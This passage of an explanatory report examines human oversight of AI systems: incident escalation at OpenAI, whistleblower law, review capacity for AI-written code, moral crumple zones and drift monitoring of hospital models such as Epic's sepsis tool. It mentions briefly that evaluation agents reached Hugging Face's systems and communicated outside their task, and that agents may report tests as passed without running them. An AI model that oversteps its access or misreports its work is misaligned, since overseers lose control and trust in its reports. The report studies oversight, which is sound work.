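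How well a rule like this works depends on how many false alarms it produces. If a monitor reviewed ten million agent sessions and wrongly raised a severe alert in one of every 100,000, responders would have 100 false alarms to rule out. They might then expect the next alert to be false too, or ask for a narrower definition of "severe". OpenAI could watch for this by recording how often responders overrule an alert and later checking a sample of those decisions.

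A single process would probably have helped most in early July, when different groups each knew part of the history. It would help less with a problem like the one in late May if the team that saw it did not consider it an incident. The triggers OpenAI is drafting would have to be concrete enough for a researcher with no security training to apply. "Tell the response team whenever an agent communicates outside its task" is easier to follow than "report serious misalignment". Nobody has yet published evidence on how well the new process works.

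### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In an earlier case at OpenAI, employees recognised a danger and took it to their leaders. In February 2026 an attacker carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that OpenAI's automated review had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. After the attack, OpenAI said the conversations had not met its standard for telling the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

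Here the warning reached people with authority. A better reporting channel would have made no difference, because the disagreement was over the threshold. A person who describes violence in June and attacks in February may never meet a test of whether violence is "imminent", however worrying the conversations are.

A lower threshold can also do harm. Many people write about violence because they are working on a novel or are angry, and a visit from armed police can itself be dangerous. If one in 1,000 flagged users were planning an attack, reporting all of them would send the police to 999 people who weren't for every one who was. The employees who wanted to call the police had formed their view before the attack, so their concern was not a product of hindsight, which can make earlier signs seem clearer than they were. After the attack, OpenAI changed its criteria and said it would report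 the same account under the new ones.

The decision-makers in such a case should at least record their reasons and the strongest argument against them. The company could then review a sample of its refusals, including those that were not followed by a tragedy, to learn whether its threshold is right. Without such a review, it will tend to discover that a threshold is too high only when someone is hurt.

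### Reporting channels and whistleblower protection

An employee whose manager ignores a warning may be able to report it elsewhere in the company. Many companies have a hotline or a compliance office for this, and OpenAI's policy on raising concerns has a category for AI safety. The route is less direct for contractors and other outside workers. Unless the concern involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency, OpenAI asks them to go first to their own employer, where the warning could be lost before it reaches OpenAI.

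California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to provide such a route. They must let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. The company has to update the person who made the report every month, and inform its officers and directors of reports and responses at least every quarter. This means a manager who would rather not hear about a problem can't keep it from the board.

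SB 53 also protects these employees from retaliation if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct. In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of AI companies objected that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

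The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who sees something alarming may not be covered. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee worried about a German wiki would struggle to argue that it came close to that threshold. The act's list of protected recipients also does not include journalists. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like these.

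Even a broader law would have helped only some of the people in OpenAI's record. Whistleblower protection is for employees who believe something is wrong and cannot get a hearing. It might have protected the investigators who met resistance, according to the anonymous accounts, when they tried to look further. The on-call staff of 27 June had no reason to use it because they thought the evaluation could safely continue. The leaders who handled the July incident could not report facts that nobody had given them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the employees' warning had already reached the company's top leaders.

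These channels are also slow compared with AI agents. If someone at OpenAI had filed an anonymous report on 5 July objecting to any restart of the evaluations, the company could have taken a month to send its first update under SB 53. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

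## Named overseers without time, knowledge or authority

An organisation may require a named person to approve each of an AI system's decisions, to catch mistakes before they do harm. Suppose the invented insurer appoints an overseer who must sign every rejection before the customer hears about it. She receives 300 rejections in an eight-hour day, which gives her 96 seconds for each. Her screen shows the assistant's summary of the claim, but not the hospital letter that explains why the customer reported it late. If she suspects that the assistant is handling late claims wrongly, she can refuse to sign those rejections, but only the head of claims can stop the assistant. The insurer's files will still show that a person approved every rejection it sends.

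She lacks time, knowledge and authority, and gaining one would not give her the others. Even with an hour for each claim, she could not see the letter, and seeing it would not let her stop the assistant. People often call approval like hers a rubber stamp because she signs without being able to check.

### Decisions that arrive faster than people can check them

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, analyse the shortage of time in companies where AI agents write software. An agent proposes a change to the code, automated tests check it, and an engineer approves it before it goes into use. The engineer has authority, meaning the formal right to put the change into effect, with or without understanding it. Capacity means being able to work out, in the time available, what the change does and how it could fail, well enough to answer for it. Romanchuk and Bondar speak of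 a responsibility vacuum when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both. (Researchers had earlier used the phrase for fragmented responsibility for AI in hospitals.)

The model compares two rates. G is the number of decisions a day that need approval, and H is the number that people can properly check. A team of eight reviewers shows how they interact:

1. Eight people working 480 minutes each have 3,840 minutes a day.
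2. If a proper check takes 40 minutes, they can check 96 changes a day, so H is 96.
3. If the agents produce 600 changes a day, G is 600, or 6.25 times H.
4. If the reviewers must approve all 600, they have 6.4 minutes for each.

This assumes that the reviewers never attend a meeting or write any code. The company would need 50 reviewers to check everything properly, and 100 if the agents doubled their output. A tool that halved the time for a proper check would raise H to 192, which is still less than a third of the changes.

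As G rises above H, reviewers have less time for each change. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that beyond some ratio of G to H, which they call τ (tau), reviewers have less than the minimum time anyone needs to understand a change. If that minimum were 20 minutes in the example, τ would be 2, and the team would reach it at 192 changes a day. Past that point, reviewers approve changes because the tests have passed. τ depends on how complex the changes are and on the reviewers' skills and tools, but the argument requires only that such a value exists.

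Romanchuk and Bondar describe crossing this threshold as a sudden change of regime rather than a gradual loss of quality. This is the least convincing part of their model, because a reviewer can spot an obvious mistake in six minutes, and some changes are only a line long. A team could also read 96 changes carefully and sign the other 504 unread, and so understand some decisions fully and others not at all. Either way, eight people cannot understand 600 such changes in a day.

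### Why more tests might not help

After a failure, companies often add more automated tests. These can show that a program runs and passes the checks somebody thought to write, but not that the checks are sufficient or that a change to the program does what people wanted.

Romanchuk and Bondar think that extra tests make the vacuum worse in two ways. First, reviewers who are short of time check whatever is fastest to check, and a row of green ticks takes seconds to read. A reviewer with 6.4 minutes who spends one minute on test results has 5.4 left for the code, but may have only 3.4 left if the company triples the number of results. Second, reviewers gradually come to treat looking at test results as the whole review, and they stop routinely reading code. H then falls even though the company employs as many reviewers as before.

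Some test results are also less reliable than they appear, because the software that coordinates agents may accept an agent's report that the tests passed without running the tests itself. After a failure, the reviewer can still point to those results, and everyone will have followed the procedure even though nobody who approved the change understood it.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* presents an argument without data. Romanchuk and Bondar write that their conclusion follows from their assumptions and needs no empirical validation. That is fair for responsibility as they define it, but it leaves open whether extra tests make the software worse. Suppose 30 of the 600 daily changes are faulty. The tests catch 18 of them and hurried reviewers catch a quarter of the remaining 12, so 9 get through. If better tests catch 24 and the reviewers stop catching any, 6 get through. The company then understands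 its software less but has fewer faults, which is an overall improvement unless the remaining six are the most harmful kind.

The model also assumes that tools can raise H only so far, although AI may help people review code as well as write it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. But 89 per cent also checked whether AI-posted comments were valid, which takes time. A reviewer who skips that check and trusts the AI's explanation is again approving code without understanding it.

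### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a medium-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, but review did not keep up.

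| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly changes per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes made at the company roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. This is roughly what the model predicts when people's capacity to check stays the same. A reviewer can still approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, and He and colleagues did not measure how well reviewers understood the code.

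The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss some defects and outages, and code that will be hard to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a fault before anyone undoes the change, and people were reading less of the code.

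AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to acceptance. This suggests reviewers did not just approve them without scrutiny. Late in the study, the company began to let automated tools approve some changes, so no human had to sign off on those, even as a formality.

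These results are evidence against the fear that software soon breaks when people read less of its code, at least at one company with generous budgets and many new projects. They do not refute Romanchuk and Bondar, who predicted a loss of understanding rather than more faults. A count of reverts over a few months does not measure whether anyone will know how to repair the code in a crisis.

Publicly visible projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no trace of AI, a rate that held steady. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account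 for much of it. Among "fleet operators", a label that suggests people running many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

### How WhatsApp's reviewers saw their own role

Even reviewers with enough time may not know what they are liable for when they approve a change. Mao, Kapus and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Meta, describe in *WhatsCode* 25 months of AI-written code at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Some reviewers assumed they had no liability for AI-written changes and accepted them as inconsequential, even when the accompanying summary made clear that they were not. Others assumed they would be fully liable for anything that went wrong later, which gave them a reason to avoid complicated changes. The study does not give the number of reviewers who held each view.

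The way WhatsApp assigned reviewers seems to have made a large difference to how many of an AI's proposed fixes went into use. In a project to replace calls to an unsafe library, a dedicated team reviewed the proposals, and 83 per cent of the unedited ones went into use. In another project, the proposals went to the engineers who owned the affected code, scattered across the organisation, and the figure was 31 per cent. Mao and colleagues report that these engineers ignored more of the proposals, which eventually expired. The kinds of fix may explain part of the difference, since the two projects dealt with different problems in different programming languages.

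The dedicated team accepted most proposals, but its record suggests that it was not rubber-stamping them. Of 632 proposals, it accepted 252 unchanged, edited 312 before accepting them and abandoned 68. Most of the edits were minor, such as formatting and naming, but editing about half of the proposals is a sign that the team was reading them.

Mao and colleagues recommend that reviewers own the AI-written code they approve, with a clear way to escalate or undo risky changes. Romanchuk and Bondar think such personal ownership becomes impossible at scale. The two positions are compatible because they concern different volumes of work. WhatsApp's engineers can own what they approve when they accept about four AI-written changes a day (just over 3,000 in 25 months), but the team facing 600 changes a day could not.

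### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays both the report and Amazon's denial. Amazon also published a reply denying that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

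Other evidence suggests that Amazon did tighten some checks. NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell announced temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical systems. Amazon's denial concerned engineers who use AI, so a rule covering all changes to those systems would not contradict it. After an earlier incident involving the AI coding tool Kiro at AWS, its cloud business, Amazon itself announced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

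The two sides also disagree about AI's part in the March outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document prepared for an internal meeting, and that a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" had been deleted from the later one. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company blames its systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

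If Amazon's account is right, a senior engineer's approval might not have prevented that outage. The engineer would have needed to know that the wiki page was out of date, and seniority does not guarantee that. Requiring a second approval also takes time from the people who have the least of it. A senior engineer who can spare two hours a day to approve 30 changes has four minutes for each.

Managers can add to this pressure by counting completed reviews, which gives engineers a reason to finish each one quickly. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) told the company's engineers that counts of code changes and reviews were "deeply flawed" measures that could do damage if they became targets. Terkowitz still defended the counts because, for now, they correlate well with the results that matter.

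### The moral crumple zone

An overseer who could not have prevented a failure may still take the blame for it, because their name is in the records. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this role after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, quoted by EPIC). An organisation may create such a role by accident or on purpose.

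Elish was describing people who had only limited control over what the system did. An Observer column reproduced on Memex gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car. In each case, people had to supervise automation that worked most of the time, then deal with it when it failed.

The insurer's overseer could easily become another example. If a newspaper discovered the wrongly rejected claims, the company could truthfully say that a trained employee had approved each rejection. It might then discipline her and give her successor the same workload and screen. Blaming her, like blaming the computer, would end the search for causes early.

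### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the investigators' account quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. *Blind Spot* explains that the system kept reclassifying her and restarted its tracking each time, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's developers had switched off the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. The system alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was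 less than four metres from Herzberg.

The operator was not watching the road. She told investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that examined the crash, that she had been monitoring the driving system's display. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. The alert came too late to help anyone, but an operator who was looking ahead might well have had time to brake.

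The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The table compares the company's position with the operator's.

| | Uber | The operator |
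|---|---|---|
| What they did | Switched off emergency braking; cut the crew from two operators to one less than five months earlier; had no separate safety division or formal safety plan | Looked away from the road for an extended period |
| What they could have changed | The software, the crew, the supervision and whether to test on public roads | The car's speed and direction, if she noticed the danger in time |
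| What followed | A settlement with Herzberg's family, changes to its safety practices, and no criminal charges | A charge of negligent homicide in 2020, a guilty plea to endangerment in 2023, and three years of supervised probation |

The information about Uber's crew and safety organisation comes from Fortune, and Streetsblog (2019) reports the settlement and the decision not to charge the company or its officials.

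The operator only partly fits Elish's description. She could have braked at any moment, so she had more control than the insurer's overseer and would not be excused under Thompson's test of individual responsibility. But Uber had given one person a long, monotonous watch over a system that rarely required her to intervene, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down. The managers would not be excused under the test either, since they should have known that a lone operator's attention tends to drift. The NTSB faulted both the operator and the company, while the criminal courts dealt only with the operator.

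That difference could have arisen without prosecutors setting out to protect Uber, because criminal law usually requires proof of what a particular person did and knew. An interior camera had recorded the operator. The decisions to switch off the braking and cut the crew passed through an organisation, where Thompson's problem of many hands makes such proof much harder to find, so the person closest to the failure is also the easiest to convict.

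### Fewer decisions, whole batches and the power to stop

Romanchuk and Bondar offer companies three choices. They can slow the agents down until people can check everything. They can make somebody responsible for a whole batch of changes, or for a system, instead of for each change. Or they can let the system decide and accept that the organisation as a whole is liable. A company that makes the third choice acknowledges that nobody answers for individual decisions, but does nothing to change that.

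Of the three options, only slowing down ensures that a person understands every decision. The team of eight would have to give up 504 of its 600 daily changes, which few companies would accept. Companies could instead reduce the number of decisions that need a person. WhatsApp did something like this by sorting tasks into four levels of risk, from those the AI could complete by itself to those a human had to lead.

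Suppose 60 of the 600 changes affect payments or customers' data. Checking those properly takes 2,400 of the team's 3,840 minutes. The remaining 1,440 minutes would allow 2.7 minutes for each of the other 540 changes, too little to understand most of them. The team would do better to pick 36 at random and spend 40 minutes on each. If 5 per cent of the 540 were faulty, and reviewers recognised every fault they saw, the sample would contain at least one faulty change on about 84 per cent of days. The company would then know roughly how often its unread changes were wrong. The weak point is the sorting, because a change that somebody wrongly marks as low-risk will probably go unread.

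Batch ownership suits the 540 changes better than individual approval. The owner would not need to understand each change but would answer for how the software performed after all of them. To do that, they would need to see failures, complaints and the results of the daily sample. This keeps most of the speed, but the company accepts that some faults will reach customers before anyone finds them. Batch ownership is a poor choice where a single mistake can kill someone. If the owner cannot slow the agents down, the company will also have replaced 600 meaningless signatures with one and created a new moral crumple zone.

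Whichever arrangement a company chooses, the person accountable for the system needs the power to stop it. Some laws on human oversight include the same principle. For software, this means being able to block new changes and undo recent ones without first asking the manager whose deadline will be affected. The Uber operator could stop the car but got no useful warning. The insurer's overseer cannot stop the assistant, even if she sees signs of a problem in the files in front of her.

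Stopping a system also has to limit the damage. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes two large outages in November 2026, at Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which routine changes caused problems that safeguards failed to detect or contain. Nobody has linked either outage to AI. The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as its main ones, so it had no independent fallback. An owner who knows that switching off a system will leave customers without service is likely to hesitate, so the insurer would need staff who could still process claims by hand.

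Overseers may also hesitate to stop a system if they expect to get into trouble when it turns out to be working properly. The insurer could agree in advance not to penalise anyone for pausing the assistant in good faith, and could rehearse a pause every few months. A rehearsal would show whether the overseer can reach the switch and how long the claims department can manage without the assistant.

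## Who checks a system after it goes into use

The power to stop a system is of little use if nobody notices when it starts to fail. An overseer who reviews one decision at a time may miss a slow decline, so somebody has to keep comparing many past decisions with their outcomes for as long as the system runs. Researchers have studied this work closely in hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81 per cent of US hospitals used AI in 2025, and 69 per cent used predictive AI, which estimates, for example, a patient's risk of becoming dangerously ill.

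### Why performance drifts

A predictive model trained on the records of past patients works well only while new patients and their records resemble the old ones. A new disease, a different scanner or a change in treatment guidelines can make them differ, which specialists call drift. For example, a model may have learned to raise a patient's risk score when a certain blood test is ordered, because doctors ordered it mainly when they suspected an infection. If the hospital then starts giving the test to everyone on admission, the model will produce many false alarms, even though its code hasn't changed.

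Researchers often measure such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who has the condition than to one who does not. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC moved between 0.66 and 0.74 during its first 19 weeks of use. To find and deal with a decline, somebody has to do four things.

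| Task | What it involves | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Recording each prediction and what later happened to the patient | Outcomes can take weeks to appear, and doctors may disagree about them |
| Compare | Setting the results beside those from launch, for all patients and for separate groups | Small groups produce few cases |
| Investigate | Finding out whether the patients, the equipment, medical practice or the model changed | Different departments know about each of these |
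| Correct or withdraw | Retraining the model, changing the score that triggers an alert, or switching it off | This takes authority, and the vendor may control the model |

Detecting a decline in a model's performance can take a long time. Suppose a hospital has 40 cases a month of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its model catches 60 per cent of them, or 24. If that rate falls to 50 per cent, the model will catch about 20. But the monthly count typically varies by about three in either direction by chance, so a single month with 20 is weak evidence of a decline. Over a year the model would catch 240 cases instead of 288, a difference that chance would almost never produce. A hospital a quarter of the size would need four years to gather equally strong evidence.

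A successful warning can make a model look wrong, because doctors act on it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe how treatment changes the outcomes by which a hospital later judges the model. If a model flags 100 patients, 40 of them might become critically ill without extra care. If early treatment prevents this in 20 of those 40, the records will show that the model was right about only 20 patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) warns of the opposite error, in which doctors who believe a gloomy prediction may treat a patient less, and the patient then does badly, as predicted. A fall in measured accuracy is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but not always to withdraw it.

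### Tasks that nobody claims

For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 people about what happens to hospital AI after launch. Ten worked in clinical informatics (managing hospitals' data and software), five were experts in law or ethics, three were computer scientists and three were clinicians. Nearly all of them discussed drift or flaws in data and models, and most could describe a specific model that had failed. In almost every case, people had discovered the decline by chance or through an improvised check.

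Owens and colleagues use the term "responsibility vacuum" for maintenance work that involves several professions but that nobody claims, that employers undervalue and that staff do inconsistently. Unlike Romanchuk and Bondar's vacuum, this kind does not depend on the volume of decisions, so even a hospital with one slow, simple model could have it.

The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". The hospital then decided to check its models once a year. A physician at another academic centre described later comparing a tool's overall performance with the published figures. Some organisations had dashboards that tracked drift, and one team retrained its models when their results crossed set limits, after allowing for ordinary variation, such as between Mondays and Fridays. But participants who described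 such procedures also called them "pie in the sky". Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintenance, even at large academic institutions building their own AI.

A computer scientist who had worked in a medical institution's IT department recalled that the laboratory system there produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. This single recollection includes no information about whether patients were harmed. The system was not an AI model, but any model that used its results would also have received wrong inputs for six months.

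When asked who should do the monitoring, participants tended to suggest somebody else. A machine-learning researcher thought it was not a researcher's job, but doubted that hospital IT teams could do it because old software already overwhelmed them. Another computer scientist said IT was "too busy keeping the lights on". A legal expert thought hospitals relied too much on doctors to catch errors, and compared this to a football team that sends everyone off the field except the goalkeeper. Several nurses might each see one odd result, months apart, for patients from the same small group, and have no way to connect them. The claims handlers at the invented insurer had the same difficulty.

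The machine-learning researcher suggested a new, well-paid job for checking systems in use. An informatics specialist pointed to hospital laboratories, which under US rules must check nationally approved tests locally and appoint a director as the single point of contact. Other participants wanted something like a car's service manual, with set intervals for examining each model.

All the participants did some academic research, so the study provides little evidence about small hospitals without researchers. These hospitals probably have fewer people who could do the work.

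### How many hospitals report monitoring

National figures look much better than the interviews. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey of US hospitals. Of those with predictive AI in their electronic records, 79 per cent said they evaluated or monitored models after launch, and 58 per cent said they did so for all or most of their models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* understates the share that did any monitoring by giving it as 58 per cent. Richwine and colleagues' figures from the 2025 survey cover the use of AI but not its evaluation.

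The 2024 survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and hospitals could name several groups.

| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Heads of divisions or departments | 60% |
| A committee for clinical decision support | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| More than one of these | 74% |

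The survey and the interviews may both be accurate. A hospital that checks each of its models once a year can truthfully report that it monitors them, and Owens and colleagues would still call its practice ad hoc. The chief information officer usually answered the survey, and may know the policy better than the practice. Another 18 per cent of hospitals said they did not know whether anyone monitored their models after launch. Each hospital had chosen the person who knew most about its health IT to answer, which suggests that monitoring was not a prominent part of anyone's job at many of these hospitals.

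Several groups can evaluate a model better than one if they divide the work, because clinicians understand the harm and IT staff understand the data. A quarter of hospitals named four accountable groups, but the published results do not show which of them measures, which investigates and which can switch a model off. If the groups have not divided these tasks, each could assume that another is checking the model.

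### Whether hospitals gain from not knowing

Owens and colleagues argue that the lack of monitoring is partly strategic. They draw on the sociologist Linsey McGoey's idea of strategic ignorance, in which people or institutions keep themselves ignorant because it serves their interests. Courts and regulators do not always hold an institution liable for harm it claims not to have known about. If a hospital measures its model's errors, it creates evidence that it knew about them, so its managers have a reason not to pay for the measurements.

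Escaping liability is a plausible incentive for hospitals to avoid monitoring, but none of the interview participants quoted says that a hospital avoided it for that reason. They talk about a fear of being "left behind". One informatics specialist said that people know very well about the bias in their models and data, but go ahead because of this fear. Such people know about the risk in general, although they may not know what their own model is doing.

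Cost and lack of staff are simpler explanations, and there is more direct evidence for them. In a Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders, reported by Advisory Board (2025), the median hospital allocated 4.2 per cent of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget to AI governance and safety. The figure was 6.8 per cent for large health systems and 2.3 per cent for small hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports that only half of the health systems' finance chiefs surveyed in 2025 said they had enough resources to implement AI tools at all.

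The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If fear of liability were the main cause, the richest hospitals, which have the most to lose in court, might check their models least closely, whereas if cost were the main cause, they should check most closely. Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals and those belonging to a health system were more likely to evaluate their models' accuracy and bias, which supports the cost explanation. The comparison is not decisive, since large hospitals may also evaluate more because they worry more about regulators and their reputation.

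Cost is also only a partial explanation, because a hospital that can afford to buy and launch a model has chosen not to budget for checking it. Managers may get credit for launching a model but only trouble for finding a fault in it, which would discourage monitoring even if nobody thought about lawsuits. The available evidence supports this combination of tight budgets and a preference for new projects better than it supports deliberate ignorance. A stronger test would be to offer hospitals free monitoring and see which refuse it, and why.

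### Vendor or hospital

A vendor knows how its model works and can compare results from many customers, while a hospital knows its own patients and equipment. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, asked 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, who should monitor AI that analyses scans. The radiologists generally thought vendors and hospitals should share the job. Several thought the hospital should do most of it because it owes the patient a duty of care, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework".

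Vendors of medical AI have legal duties to follow their products after sale, but hospitals cannot count on them for much help with monitoring. One radiologist said the vendor had offered no monitoring suggestions and no way to give feedback. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9 per cent of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with plans for surveillance after launch. Even a vendor willing to monitor its product may lack the data, because a hospital's privacy rules can prevent the vendor from seeing patient outcomes.

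Ten of the 16 radiologists were not monitoring AI at all, mainly because their projects were at an early stage. The most common complaint was a lack of time and money, and one radiologist did the work unpaid. Another radiologist pointed out that nobody had defined an "AI adverse event", whereas doctors have an established way to report harm from drugs. Without a definition, a radiologist who sees the AI miss a tumour may not know whether to report it or to whom. Chow was working for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the participants, which might have softened their criticism of vendors.

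Agreeing to share responsibility does not settle who does the work. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) discussed a tool that predicts depression after childbirth. They found that everyone wanted accountability but disagreed about where it lay. Patients looked to care providers and institutions, health professionals wanted clearer roles, and developers emphasised shared responsibility. A workable contract would have to be more specific. It could require the vendor to announce every change and report faults found at other hospitals, and require the hospital to measure outcomes and name the person who can switch the model off.

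### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic records to US hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Only 12 per cent of those alerts were correct, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

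The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference largely to what each side counted as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of public health agencies and ignored scores from after treatment began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more cases.

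The 2021 test compared Michigan's results with the vendor's figures, not with earlier Michigan results, so it did not detect drift. It did show that a hospital can use a weak model for a long time without knowing it is weak. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a model performs across a whole population.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version in all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The table shows the results when the researchers set each system's alert threshold to catch 60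 per cent of cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to trigger an alert | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. The results also leave out the 10 to 30 per cent of cases that began within an hour of the patient's arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the scores in that period.

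Outside tests have become more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's models and put the first sepsis version's average AUC at 0.65. In one of the studies, its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also fell below the company's reported range, though the readmission model did so only slightly.

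These results have not led every hospital to change models. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, but that more than 100 organisations, many of which may run several hospitals, still used the first. Michigan used the first version for alerts until it switched in late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their results. It may have had good reasons, since a weak warning can be better than none and there was no second version until 2022. The case fits poorly with the theory of strategic ignorance, because a hospital's own staff measured the fault and made it public. However, publishing such a paper can help an academic researcher's career, and most hospitals employ few academic researchers.

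### What hospitals have built

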